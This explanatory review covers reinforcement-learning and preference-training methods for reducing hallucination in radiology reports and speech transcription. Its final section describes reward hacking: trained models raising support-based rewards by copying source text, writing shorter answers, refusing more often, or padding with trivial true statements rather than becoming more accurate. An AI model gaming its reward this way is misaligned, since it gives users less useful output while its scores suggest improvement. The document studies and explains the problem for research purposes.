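The study by Zhao and colleagues does not reproduce the result of Banerjee and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many references to earlier scans the reports contain, and their main measure of accuracy closely resembles the first part of the reward. The diagnostic labels don't cover invented comparisons with earlier scans, and rewarding similar writing style could encourage them, since radiologists often write comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model's report still contains the word "unchanged".

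Other rewards have similar weaknesses. *DobicVLM* (2026) gives 30% of its reward for using the correct headings, one of which is "Comparison", so a model is rewarded for including that section even if it has nothing to compare. Another 35% depends on how much the wording of the report's conclusion overlaps with the reference. *REVA-PO* (2026) states that reinforcement learning reduced hallucinated content, but supports this with example cases.

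Matching a reference report also means matching the writing habits of the radiologist who wrote it. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite reference reports in different styles. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of the rewritten reports they checked would lead to the same clinical decisions. But just shortening the descriptions of normal findings changed how nine report-writing models ranked on the RadCliQ measure, and the third-placed model moved to first. Some developers use such measures as training rewards, so their models may learn a reporting style along with the findings.

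*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward tied more closely to the image. Before writing its report, the model draws boxes around anatomical regions on the X-ray and describes each one. Part of the reward depends on how well the boxes overlap with the correct regions. This encourages the model to locate regions accurately, but it can still box the heart correctly and call it "stable", which implies a comparison with an earlier X-ray.

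### When the reference leaves something out

The study closest in design to that of Banerjee and colleagues is *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026). It also edits reports to make pairs that differ in one respect, but with the opposite aim of getting the model to mention findings that radiologists leave out. When the researchers compared reports with radiologists' separate readings of the same images, the reports had omitted 14 of 32 enlarged hearts and 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

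If a report doesn't mention an enlarged heart, ordinary preference training treats the version without it as the better one. Suppose 30 of 100 X-rays show an enlarged heart but the reports mention only 17. In the other 13 cases, training would teach the model to leave out a real finding. Kobayashi and colleagues correct for this with the loss

$$R = \alpha R_p^{+} - \alpha R_p^{-} + R_X^{-}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the true share of X-rays with the finding, here 0.3. The term $R_p^{+}$ is the average loss for preferring the version that mentions the finding, calculated from the 17 reported cases. The term $R_X^{-}$ is the average loss for preferring the version without it, calculated from all 100 X-rays. Those 100 include the 30 enlarged hearts, so the formula subtracts their contribution, $\alpha R_p^{-}$, which is estimated from the 17 reported cases.

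The correction requires a good estimate of $\alpha$ and assumes that radiologists omit the finding at random, but in practice they are more likely to omit mild cases. Kobayashi and colleagues partly allow for this by treating each combination of finding, location and severity separately, and they report consistent improvements in detecting several conditions. Their work shows that the reference report can be unreliable both because it contains comparisons that the model can't make and because it omits findings that the image shows.

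### Supplying the earlier scan

Li and colleagues object to removing comparisons from the training data because a model may then be unable to describe real changes when it does have an earlier scan. The same concern applies to DPO, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test for it. Li and colleagues instead adjust the model's internal activations while it writes, and developers can switch this adjustment off when an earlier scan is available. On MIMIC-CXR, the adjustment reduced one model's average from 0.22 to 0.16 sentences with invented comparisons per report. It had no effect on LLaVA-Med, which already rarely made such comparisons.

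Developers can also give the model the earlier scans, as in *TALON* (2026), which compares the current X-ray with each previous one. The model then has a basis for its comparisons, but they can still be wrong. In an experiment in *TRACE* (2026), a model received both the earlier and the current image but had not been trained to locate its findings on them. It answered "stable" in every case and was right 43.8% of the time, because "stable" was the most common correct answer.

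Invented comparisons remained common in late 2026. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 22 examinations from outside their training data. Physicians found unsupported comparisons over time in 20 of the baseline model's reports and in 9 of the reports from a model that checks retrieved reports against the image. The second model had no preference training, and its agreement with the reference diagnoses was very low on these examinations (an F1 score of 0.071).

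## How is it used to stop transcription models inventing speech?

Speech recognition models sometimes write sentences nobody said. Developers can train against these errors by basing the reward on how few mistakes the model makes, or by pairing the correct transcript with a faulty one for DPO.

### Why a transcriber writes over silence

Researchers have studied the problem most closely in Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model. Its encoder converts up to 30 seconds of audio into numerical representations. Its decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, using those representations and the text it has already written. The decoder is therefore a language model that also receives audio. Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that when the audio contains little or no speech, the decoder falls back on writing whatever fluent text is likely. Whisper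 is also bad at stopping, which it must do to leave a silent passage blank.

Whisper's training data probably made this worse. The model learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts that nobody had checked by hand. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out that such data can pair silence, noise or music with arbitrary text. The invented phrases fit this explanation. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 audio files without speech, and it wrote words for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Others credited whoever wrote a video's subtitles.

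Whisper's output depends on a clip's length as well as its sound. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same 200 clips, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty, and often produced different words for the same clip.

A different model design makes invented speech much less common. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared Whisper with a model that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns each short slice of audio either a piece of text or a "blank". On 8,732 clips of city noise from the UrbanSound8K collection, the CTC model produced text for 13.5% and Whisper for 99.97%.

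Many newer systems connect an audio encoder to a general-purpose language model, which has an even stronger bias towards likely next words. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) traces these systems' hallucinations mainly to attention that favours text over audio. It proposes changing the model's structure by adding information about how audio and text line up, along with layers that attend to the audio.

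Published hallucination rates depend heavily on what counts as an output. For the same version of Whisper and the same city noises, Aparin and colleagues report a rate of 96%, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76%. Both studies excluded outputs that Whisper would have discarded based on its estimates, but they used different rules to identify them. In transcripts of 42 clips of background sound from an empty room, Zolkepli found words in 61.9%, but the rate rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts as output.

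### What word error rate hides

Word error rate (WER) compares a model's transcript with a correct one:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number deleted, $I$ the number inserted and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. $I$ has no upper limit, so the rate can exceed 100%. Suppose the patient with the cough says "No chest pain" and then waits while the doctor types. If the model writes "No chest pain. Thank you for watching, see you next time", it has inserted eight words after three correct ones, which gives a WER of 267%.

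An average over a long recording can hide the same kind of error. If the transcript of a 2,000-word consultation is perfect except for an invented "I take warfarin every evening", the WER is only 0.25%. A transcript with 40 trivial mishearings scores 2%, so the one with the invented blood thinner ranks as much better. Shivakumar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a low WER can conceal large hallucinations.

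A high average WER can also overstate how often a model hallucinates. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. The WER rose to 104.8%, but they detected hallucinations in only about a fifth of the resulting files. Much of the total error came from a minority of transcripts with long runs of invented or repeated words.

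WER can't measure text invented for clips without speech, because it divides by $N$, the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero for these clips. Researchers instead report the share of these clips for which the model writes something, usually called the hallucination rate. This rate doesn't measure whether the model still transcribes real speech.

Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings that includes speakers with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented passages were more common for speakers who paused for longer.

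### Amazon's experiment with GRPO

Shivakumar and colleagues at Amazon tested whether reinforcement learning could reduce such errors. They connected a speech encoder to language models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 88,000 hours of transcribed speech in several languages. They then trained the models further with GRPO on the same data, using the human-written transcripts as feedback.

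The researchers tried three rewards: negative WER, the negative total number of errors, and an exact-match reward of 1 for a perfect transcript and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model writes four transcripts of "No chest pain", one perfect, two with a single wrong word and one with the eight invented words. GRPO would give them these advantages:

| Transcript | Errors | Negative WER | Total errors | Exact match |
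|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.73 |
| One wrong word | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.58 |
| Another wrong word | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.58 |
| Eight invented words | 8 | −1.72 | −1.72 | −0.58 |

An exact-match reward gives the same score to a transcript with a small slip and one with an invented sentence. The model also learns nothing when every transcript in the group contains an error, which is common with difficult audio, because they all get the same score.

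The other two rewards differ only by the factor $N$, which is the same for every transcript of one recording. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels $N$, so the two rewards give identical advantages. Shivakumar and colleagues expected the total-errors reward to concentrate training on the worst transcripts, but it shouldn't do so under the formula in their paper. The small differences they found between the two rewards may come from chance or from other settings.

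The most striking results come from the AMI collection of recorded meetings, which the researchers left out of the training data. The table shows errors per 100 spoken words for meetings recorded with a single distant microphone, with negative WER as the reward.

| Model | Inserted | Deleted | Substituted | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SFT | 56.7 | 16.6 | 14.6 | 87.9% |
| 2B, GRPO | 7.4 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 37.6% |
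| 8B, SFT | 195.4 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 228.0% |
| 8B, GRPO | 9.0 | 20.2 | 10.5 | 39.7% |

Before GRPO, the 8B model inserted almost two words for every word spoken. Training removed 95% of these insertions, but deletions rose from 17.4% to 20.2% of the words spoken and became about half of the remaining errors.

Before GRPO, the larger model inserted more than three times as many words as the smaller one, even though it was more accurate on most of the familiar kinds of speech. The researchers suggest that a bigger model adapts more closely to its training data and so performs worse with unfamiliar acoustics. A model with a low WER on familiar recordings may therefore still invent speech in a noisy room.

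On those familiar recordings, GRPO made much less difference. The 8B model's WER fell from 25.5% to 21.4% on People's Speech, a varied English collection, and from 9.7% to 9.0% on speeches in the European Parliament. On audiobooks it rose slightly, from 4.87% to 4.95%. TED talks were new to the model but have clear audio, and WER on them fell only from 3.5% to 3.4%.

These figures don't show how many of the insertions were invented sentences, because some may have been repeated words or real words from another person speaking at the same time. But overlapping speakers could hardly add 195 words for every 100 in the reference, so most of the insertions were probably not real speech.

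### Why training on whole transcripts helps

During ordinary fine-tuning, the model predicts each word after seeing the correct words before it, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. In use, it predicts each word from the words it has already written, so one invented word can lead to more. *NIM4-ASR* (2026), which describes a commercial-style recogniser trained with GRPO, contrasts this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which scores complete transcripts that the model wrote itself, so errors that build up in a transcript directly lower the reward.

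The Amazon results fit this explanation. The exact-match reward reduced insertions on the AMI meetings as much as the negative WER reward did, even though it doesn't count insertions. With both rewards, the model was trained on its own complete outputs.

Shivakumar and colleagues also compared GRPO with more SFT, this time training the 2B model on AMI itself. With the distant microphone, SFT reduced the WER from 87.9% to 44.3% and GRPO reduced it to 32.0%. Even without training on AMI, GRPO had reached 37.6%, which was still better than SFT on AMI. For headset microphones, however, SFT on AMI did slightly better than GRPO without it (19.2% against 20.0%).

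Extra training on AMI, whether with SFT or GRPO, made the model worse at transcribing other speech. The researchers report that GRPO did less damage, which holds for English, French and Spanish. For German and Italian, SFT did less damage on both collections they tested.

*Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) notes that GRPO with a WER reward resembles minimum word error rate training, which speech researchers used widely before GRPO.

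### Adding a penalty for hallucination

Some developers add rules that target hallucinations. *NIM4-ASR* gives a transcript a penalty of −1 if it is more than twice as long as the correct one, or less than half as long. This rule would catch "No chest pain" followed by eight invented words, but not an invented six-word sentence in a 60-word passage. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) sets the whole reward to −1 when its rules detect repeated, non-existent or translated text. The Fun-ASR developers also give −1 to a transcript in the wrong language.

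*Diarization-Guided Qwen-ASR Adaptation for Multilingual Two-Speaker Conversational Speech* (2026) uses a reward that combines error rates with penalties for hallucination, repetition and length, but its model generates only two transcripts per recording. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with two transcripts the better one always gets the same positive advantage and the worse one the same negative advantage, however far apart their rewards are. A larger penalty for invented speech therefore has no effect unless it changes which transcript has the higher reward.

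### DPO with faulty transcripts

For DPO, developers can either write the rejected transcript artificially or collect it from the model's own failures.

*Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (Nguyen, Won and colleagues, 2026) deals with speech that switches between English and Mandarin, which models often translate into one language instead of transcribing. The researchers used a language model to create artificial rejected transcripts by translating all or part of each correct one. They made 100,766 pairs of correct and rejected transcripts, covering about 567 hours of audio, and trained three models. They measured errors by counting words in English and characters in Chinese.

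The gains varied widely by model and test set. Phi-4-multimodal's error rate fell from 71.0% to 7.4% on test clips made, like most of the training clips, by joining separate English and Chinese recordings. On real conversations from Singapore and Malaysia, it fell from 52.0% to 46.6% on one test set and from 70.0% to 61.1% on the other. MERaLiON-2, which had already trained on plenty of mixed-language speech, had a relative reduction in error rate of at most 2% on those conversations.

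Nguyen and colleagues report that hallucinations decreased too, although none of the rejected transcripts contained invented speech. In one example, Phi-4 had transcribed a short remark about Valentine's Day as "ah month" repeated 250 times, and after DPO it transcribed the remark almost correctly. They suggest that learning to preserve both languages also makes the output more stable. However, they inspected the output informally and did not count hallucinations. They also didn't fine-tune a model on the same correct transcripts for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of the preference pairs from that of additional training.

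DPO can also cause hallucinations. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to update all the weights of a third model, Qwen2-Audio, the model repeated words and hallucinated severely. They avoided this by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged.

Artificial errors need to resemble the errors developers want to remove. In *Enhancing Audiovisual Speech Recognition Through Bifocal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Lu and colleagues had ChatGPT write mishearings such as "die" for "dye". These errors teach a model about similar sounds but not how to handle silence.

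### Errors that feed on earlier errors

Some systems give the model its own transcript of the previous few sentences to help with names and ambiguous words. If that transcript is wrong, the model may repeat or extend the error. In *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used TED talks to test DPO as a remedy. They collected training clips on which their fine-tuned model had a WER above 20%, and paired each faulty transcript with the correct one.

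With two previous sentences as history, direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced the word error rate from 5.47% to 5.17%, while more supervised fine-tuning on the same difficult clips raised it to 6.10%. When the researchers replaced the history with unrelated text, DPO made a larger reduction, from 7.93% to 5.63%.

Errors could accumulate badly in their least stable models. One model, which was given five previous sentences as context and had never been trained without them, had a WER of 135.6%. More SFT reduced this to 72.6%, and DPO reduced it to 5.3%. Giving the original model unrelated text instead of its own earlier output reduced its WER to 10.7%, so the main problem was probably that its own mistakes were being fed back as input.

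Guo and colleagues had to reduce the DPO adapter to a quarter of its training strength after training, because at five-eighths the WER exceeded 50%. They attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the model fits the preference signal so closely that its output becomes less coherent. They appear to have chosen the strength using the same test recordings they report results on, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

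### A test on clinical interviews

Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on medical audio in *DiaWhisper-DPO*. They fine-tuned Whisper to transcribe depression-screening interviews and label each passage as the doctor's or the patient's. The fine-tuned model often got stuck repeating itself. The decoding program cut off these loops and retried, but it left the rest of the passage blank when the retries ran out, and a third of all the speech went untranscribed.

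The researchers collected about 500 of these loops from the training recordings and used them as rejected transcripts, with the correct transcripts as the preferred ones. On 29 English test interviews, DPO with these pairs cut the WER from 45.5% to 4.8%. More SFT in place of DPO cut it only to 44.1%. DPO with artificial errors cut it to 27.9%, so the model's own failures were a much better source of rejected transcripts than artificial ones.

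Much of this gain came from reversing damage done by the earlier fine-tuning. On the same interviews, systems that paired ordinary Whisper with a separate program to identify the speakers had a WER of about 10%. The improvement came mostly from recovering lost speech, not from removing invented sentences. The public English dataset contains only the patients' side, so the researchers generated synthetic audio of both voices from the transcripts.

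Real interviews in Chinese, with the voices altered for privacy, were harder for the model. Even after DPO, it assigned about a quarter of the turns to the wrong person. Without retries, its character error rate was 48.1%, close to ordinary Whisper's 48.9%. Li, Barata and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the output. No comparable experiment on court recordings appears to have been published.

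### Can a judge without the audio tell what was said?

All these methods need correct transcripts. Ling and Ye (2025), in *Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback*, tried to do without them. Their recogniser writes several possible transcripts of a recording, and a language model that receives only the text estimates how likely each one is in the given setting. For a recording $x$ and a transcript $y$, the reward is

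$$r(x, y) = \log P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid c) + \lambda \log P_{\text{ASR}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is a short description of the setting, such as ordering at Starbucks. $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for the text, $P_{\text{ASR}}$ is the recogniser's probability for the text given the audio, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on $P_{\text{ASR}}$.

Ling and Ye tested this on food orders, voice commands and messages containing numbers. The average WER fell from 15.0% to 12.5% with either DPO or GRPO. Training the recogniser on its own most confident transcripts, a standard method that also needs no human transcripts, gave 13.6%. The error rate for names and other key terms fell from 29.0% to about 18%. When the researchers trained the model only on the highest-scoring transcripts, using the description of the setting lowered the WER on food orders from 8.8% to 8.2%.

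The language model can introduce errors because it gives higher scores to what people usually say. Suppose the patient with the cough says "It started after the flood", which might lead the doctor to ask about mould, but the recogniser also produces "It started after the flu" as a candidate. Suppose also that the language model's log-probabilities are −21 for "flood" and −15 for "flu", and the recogniser's are −3 and −5 (all four numbers are invented). With $\lambda = 1$, the wrong transcript wins with a total of −20, against −24 for the correct one. The correct transcript wins only if $\lambda$ is above 3.

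The second term does use the audio, but through the same model that needs correcting. Aparin and colleagues note that Whisper often hallucinates text with high confidence, so a recogniser's own score may be a weak safeguard when there is no speech.

The formula discourages long inventions because each extra word lowers both log-probabilities, but a short stock phrase such as "thank you" lowers them only slightly. For the same reason, the formula can favour a transcript that leaves out a few unusual words.

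Ling and Ye showed that plausibility is a useful guide in narrow settings where people say predictable things. They did not test recordings without speech or report insertions separately, so it is unclear whether this reward makes models invent plausible speech more often. Medical consultations are less promising, since an unexpected answer may be the most important thing the patient says.

### Remedies that use no preferences

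The simplest remedy is to remove silence before the audio reaches the model. A voice activity detector is a separate program that finds speech and removes everything else. In an experiment by Barański and colleagues with sounds added before or after speech, one detector reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%, while a weaker one reduced it only to 68.3%. Without a detector, deleting repeated text and known stock phrases from the finished transcript reduced it to 17.1%. Combining the better detector with these deletions reduced it to 6.5%. However, a phrase list can't remove invented phrases that aren't on it, and it may delete a real "thanks for watching".

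Other researchers change Whisper itself. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues switched off the decoder's attention heads, the components that decide which earlier information to use, one position at a time. Three of the 20 positions accounted for most of the hallucinations on city noise. They then fine-tuned only those heads on 105 hours of audio without speech, with empty transcripts as the correct answer. When they fine-tuned the whole decoder this way, hallucinations almost vanished, but the WER on real speech rose to 100%.

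Aparin and colleagues leave Whisper's weights unchanged and adjust its encoder's activations while it runs. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They find the ten features that best predict a hallucination and shift them in the opposite direction.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method, Hallucination Space Projection, works on the decoder instead. They compare the decoder's activations on speech-free clips that cause Whisper to produce text with its activations on clips that don't, find the main directions in which these differ, and remove the part of the activations that lies along those directions. The "gated" version does this only when Whisper's first pass suggests that speech may be absent.

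The table compares the methods on Whisper large-v3. The starting rates differ because the studies counted hallucinations differently. The WER is for clearly read audiobooks.

| Method | Hallucination rate on city noise | WER on clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| Calm-Whisper | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 96.0% → 30.7% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder, two layers | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 3.7% |
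| Projection, always on | 76.1% → 0.9% | 4.1% → 13.0% |
| Projection, gated | 76.1% → 2.7% | 4.1% → 6.2% |

Calm-Whisper has the smallest effect on the transcription of real speech. On a wider set of noises, the two-layer autoencoder method reduced the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, but it raised the character error rate on one Chinese test set from 9.3% to 59.9%, partly because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech. Adjusting only the last layer gave almost the same hallucination rate, 29.0%, and harmed transcription less.

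Projection achieves its low hallucination rates partly by discarding more audio. The always-on version rejected 10.5% of the clear speech clips as silence, and the gated version rejected 2.9%. An external voice activity detector had an average hallucination rate of 5.2% across three sets of noises, close to the gated version's 4.1%. It rejected none of the speech, and its WER was 2.7%. For a developer who can add a separate program, the detector looks like the better choice.

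These three changes to Whisper stop it from producing text for clips that contain no speech, a different failure from those the preference methods address. Amazon's GRPO mainly reduced runaway insertions in noisy meetings, and the DPO experiments targeted translation, misleading history and repetition. None of these studies directly measured how often a model adds a plausible sentence, such as the invented mention of warfarin, to a real medical conversation.

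Training only on empty transcripts can also make a model miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on audio without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for ordinary Whisper. Specialising in Malay may explain part of that loss, since the phrases came from many languages.

Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", and used synthetic voices to record many of them. He trained the model on these recordings, so that it would transcribe the phrases when someone says them, and on silence and noise with empty transcripts, so that it would output nothing when no one speaks. He compared 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. Adding the phrases reduced invented words on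 real speech-free audio in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32.

The best version wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%.

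## What else does a model learn when unsupported content is penalised?

A model can avoid a penalty on unsupported content without becoming more accurate, for example by writing less. Raising a reward without serving its purpose is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely regardless of why they scored well, so a model can learn to do this without intending to cheat.

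### Three notes on one consultation

Suppose a consultation contains 12 facts that belong in the note, and a model writes three notes. Note A contains ten statements. Nine are supported and cover nine of the facts, and one is invented. Note B contains four statements, all supported, and covers four of the facts. Note C repeats note A and adds eight true but trivial statements, such as that the patient telephoned the surgery.

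| Reward | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing (1 if every statement is supported, otherwise 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error-rate penalty (minus the share of unsupported statements) | −0.10 | 0 | −0.056 |
| Claim F1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The all-or-nothing reward and the error-rate penalty both favour note B, which leaves out eight of the 12 facts. Claim F1, the reward that Jhaveri and colleagues used, ranks note B last because its recall is only 4/12. But F1 also ranks note C above note A, even though note C still contains the invention, because the trivial statements raise precision from 9/10 to 17/18 and leave recall unchanged.

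An all-or-nothing reward favours short notes even when every statement is equally reliable. If each statement has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, a note with 20 statements has no errors 36% of the time, and a note with five has none 77% of the time. The expected error rate is 5% for both, so a penalty on the error rate does not favour the shorter note. It does favour dropping any statement that is more likely than the rest to be unsupported.

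Making the penalty smaller doesn't help if it is the only reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change. The penalty's size matters only when the reward includes another part, such as coverage.

### Copying, shortening and refusing

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to answer questions from retrieved passages, using only the share of supported sentences as the reward. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, but the share of expected facts included in the answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. They then tried adding a KL penalty or a penalty for copying.

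| Training | Words per answer | Copied words | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 39% | 22% | 6% |
| Support reward | 14 | 73% | 18% | 0% |
| Support reward and KL penalty | 60 | 39% | 29% | 15% |
| Support reward and copying penalty | 37 | 12% | 67% | 65% |

Copying raises the reward because a copied sentence is nearly always supported. Before training, the sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. Each added penalty limited copying, but the model then refused more often and its answers became emptier. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The summariser that Roit and colleagues trained also drifted slightly towards copying.

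Pham and colleagues' remedy is to score each sentence separately. A sentence gets no reward if it is copied, empty or unsupported, and GRPO compares it with all the other sentences sampled for that question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Across four models and five test sets, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators who checked one model on one test set found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training, down from 33.2%. One drawback is that the trained models refused less often when the passages did not contain the answer.

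Copying is less of a problem in some documents than in others. The researchers note that a plain support reward already suits uses that call for verbatim quotation, and a clinician might want a symptom described in the patient's own words. But a note that copied the whole conversation, though faithful, would leave the next doctor to summarise it.

### What coverage costs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured how much useful content a support reward removes. They gave every question a checklist of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a list, and a third model merged the two. With $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional points covered, the coverage score is

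$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c / r_t & \text{if a required point is missing} \\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c / o_t & \text{if none is missing} \end{cases}$$

If a question has no optional points, an answer to it can score at most 0.8. A single unsupported or contradicted sentence reduces the support score $G$ from 1 to 0.

The researchers used GRPO to train two models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training set had 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document. Only the reward differed between runs. In the table, "preference" is a small bonus for answers that a judge prefers to the original model's, and "length" is a bonus that grows with the number of supported sentences. The figures are averages over four tests.

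| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: statements | Llama: fully supported | Llama: coverage | Llama: statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, length, preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support, checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
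| Support, checklist, preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers and more than doubled Llama's, but Llama's coverage fell by more than half. It fell despite a penalty for very short answers, which the researchers had added because Llama's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in early runs. Rewarding the checklist alone made both models cover more but write far fewer fully supported answers.

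Training on either mixture of support and checklist scores improved both measures over the original models. One mixture added a preference bonus, $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R_{\text{rel}}$, where $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise. Models trained on it also did better than the original models on two unrelated tests, creative writing and tasks based on unfamiliar material. Training on support alone lowered performance on both tests. Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, and Llama's success rate on the unfamiliar tasks fell from 6.4% to 1.7%.

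The average overstates Qwen's loss of coverage. About 70% of the loss comes from one test, in which the model writes biographies from memory, and coverage on that test fell sharply under every reward, including the checklist alone. Llama's coverage fell on all four tests under the support-only reward. Training and testing also used the same judging instructions, so a human reader may not see some of the improvement.

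The three notes help to explain why a mixture works. If the 12 facts are the required points and the reward is $0.5G + 0.5C$, notes A and C each score 0.30 and note B scores 0.63. The short note, B, still beats A, which is fuller but contains an error. But A would score 0.80 without its invention, so the reward favours notes that are both full and accurate. Padding adds no reward because trivial statements aren't on the checklist.

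### Diluting errors with easy truths

A model rewarded for the amount of supported content, regardless of its relevance, can learn to pad its answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised precision and the number of supported facts further, but the preference rate fell to 36.9% because the model was adding true statements that had little to do with the question. Replacing the detail reward with one for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with precision still 23.1 points above the original model's.

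*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that, for every method that produces long answers, about two fifths of those answers still contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. One of the rewards it examined increased with the number of such claims, even though that reward included a term for relevance.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical question-answering model, describes both problems in rewards that subtract a hallucination rate from a score for the quality of the answer. The model can dilute its errors with easy truths, as in note C, or say less, as in note B. Its developers try to prevent dilution in two steps. They first group claims with similar meanings and keep one from each group, so repeating a fact in different words gains nothing. They then give each remaining claim $k$ a salience weight $w_k$ and calculate

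$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k I_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $I_k$ is 1 if a search of medical sources refutes the claim or leaves it uncertain, and 0 if the sources support it. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

The grouping would catch eight rewordings of one fact but not eight different trivial facts, and the weights may not catch those either. A claim's weight is its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, so a trivial fact with its own sentence should get nearly full weight, while a wrong dose in the middle of a long sentence could get less. The weight measures how prominently the answer states a claim, which is only loosely related to how much harm the claim could do.

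To stop the model from saying less, the developers scale the penalty by the task reward $R_{\text{task}}$, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer meets the clinical criteria:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At a task reward of 0.75 the model receives less than 1% of the penalty, at 0.85 half of it and at 0.95 over 99%. It therefore learns to answer well while errors are still penalised only lightly.

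For very faulty answers, a higher task reward can therefore lower the total reward. If a fifth of an answer's weighted claims are wrong, its total reward is 0.78 with a task reward of 0.80, but 0.72 with a task reward of 0.90. Near the middle of the scale, raising the task reward lowers the total whenever the weighted error rate is above 8%. Baichuan-M3's average rate is lower than that, so the effect probably applies only to its most faulty answers.

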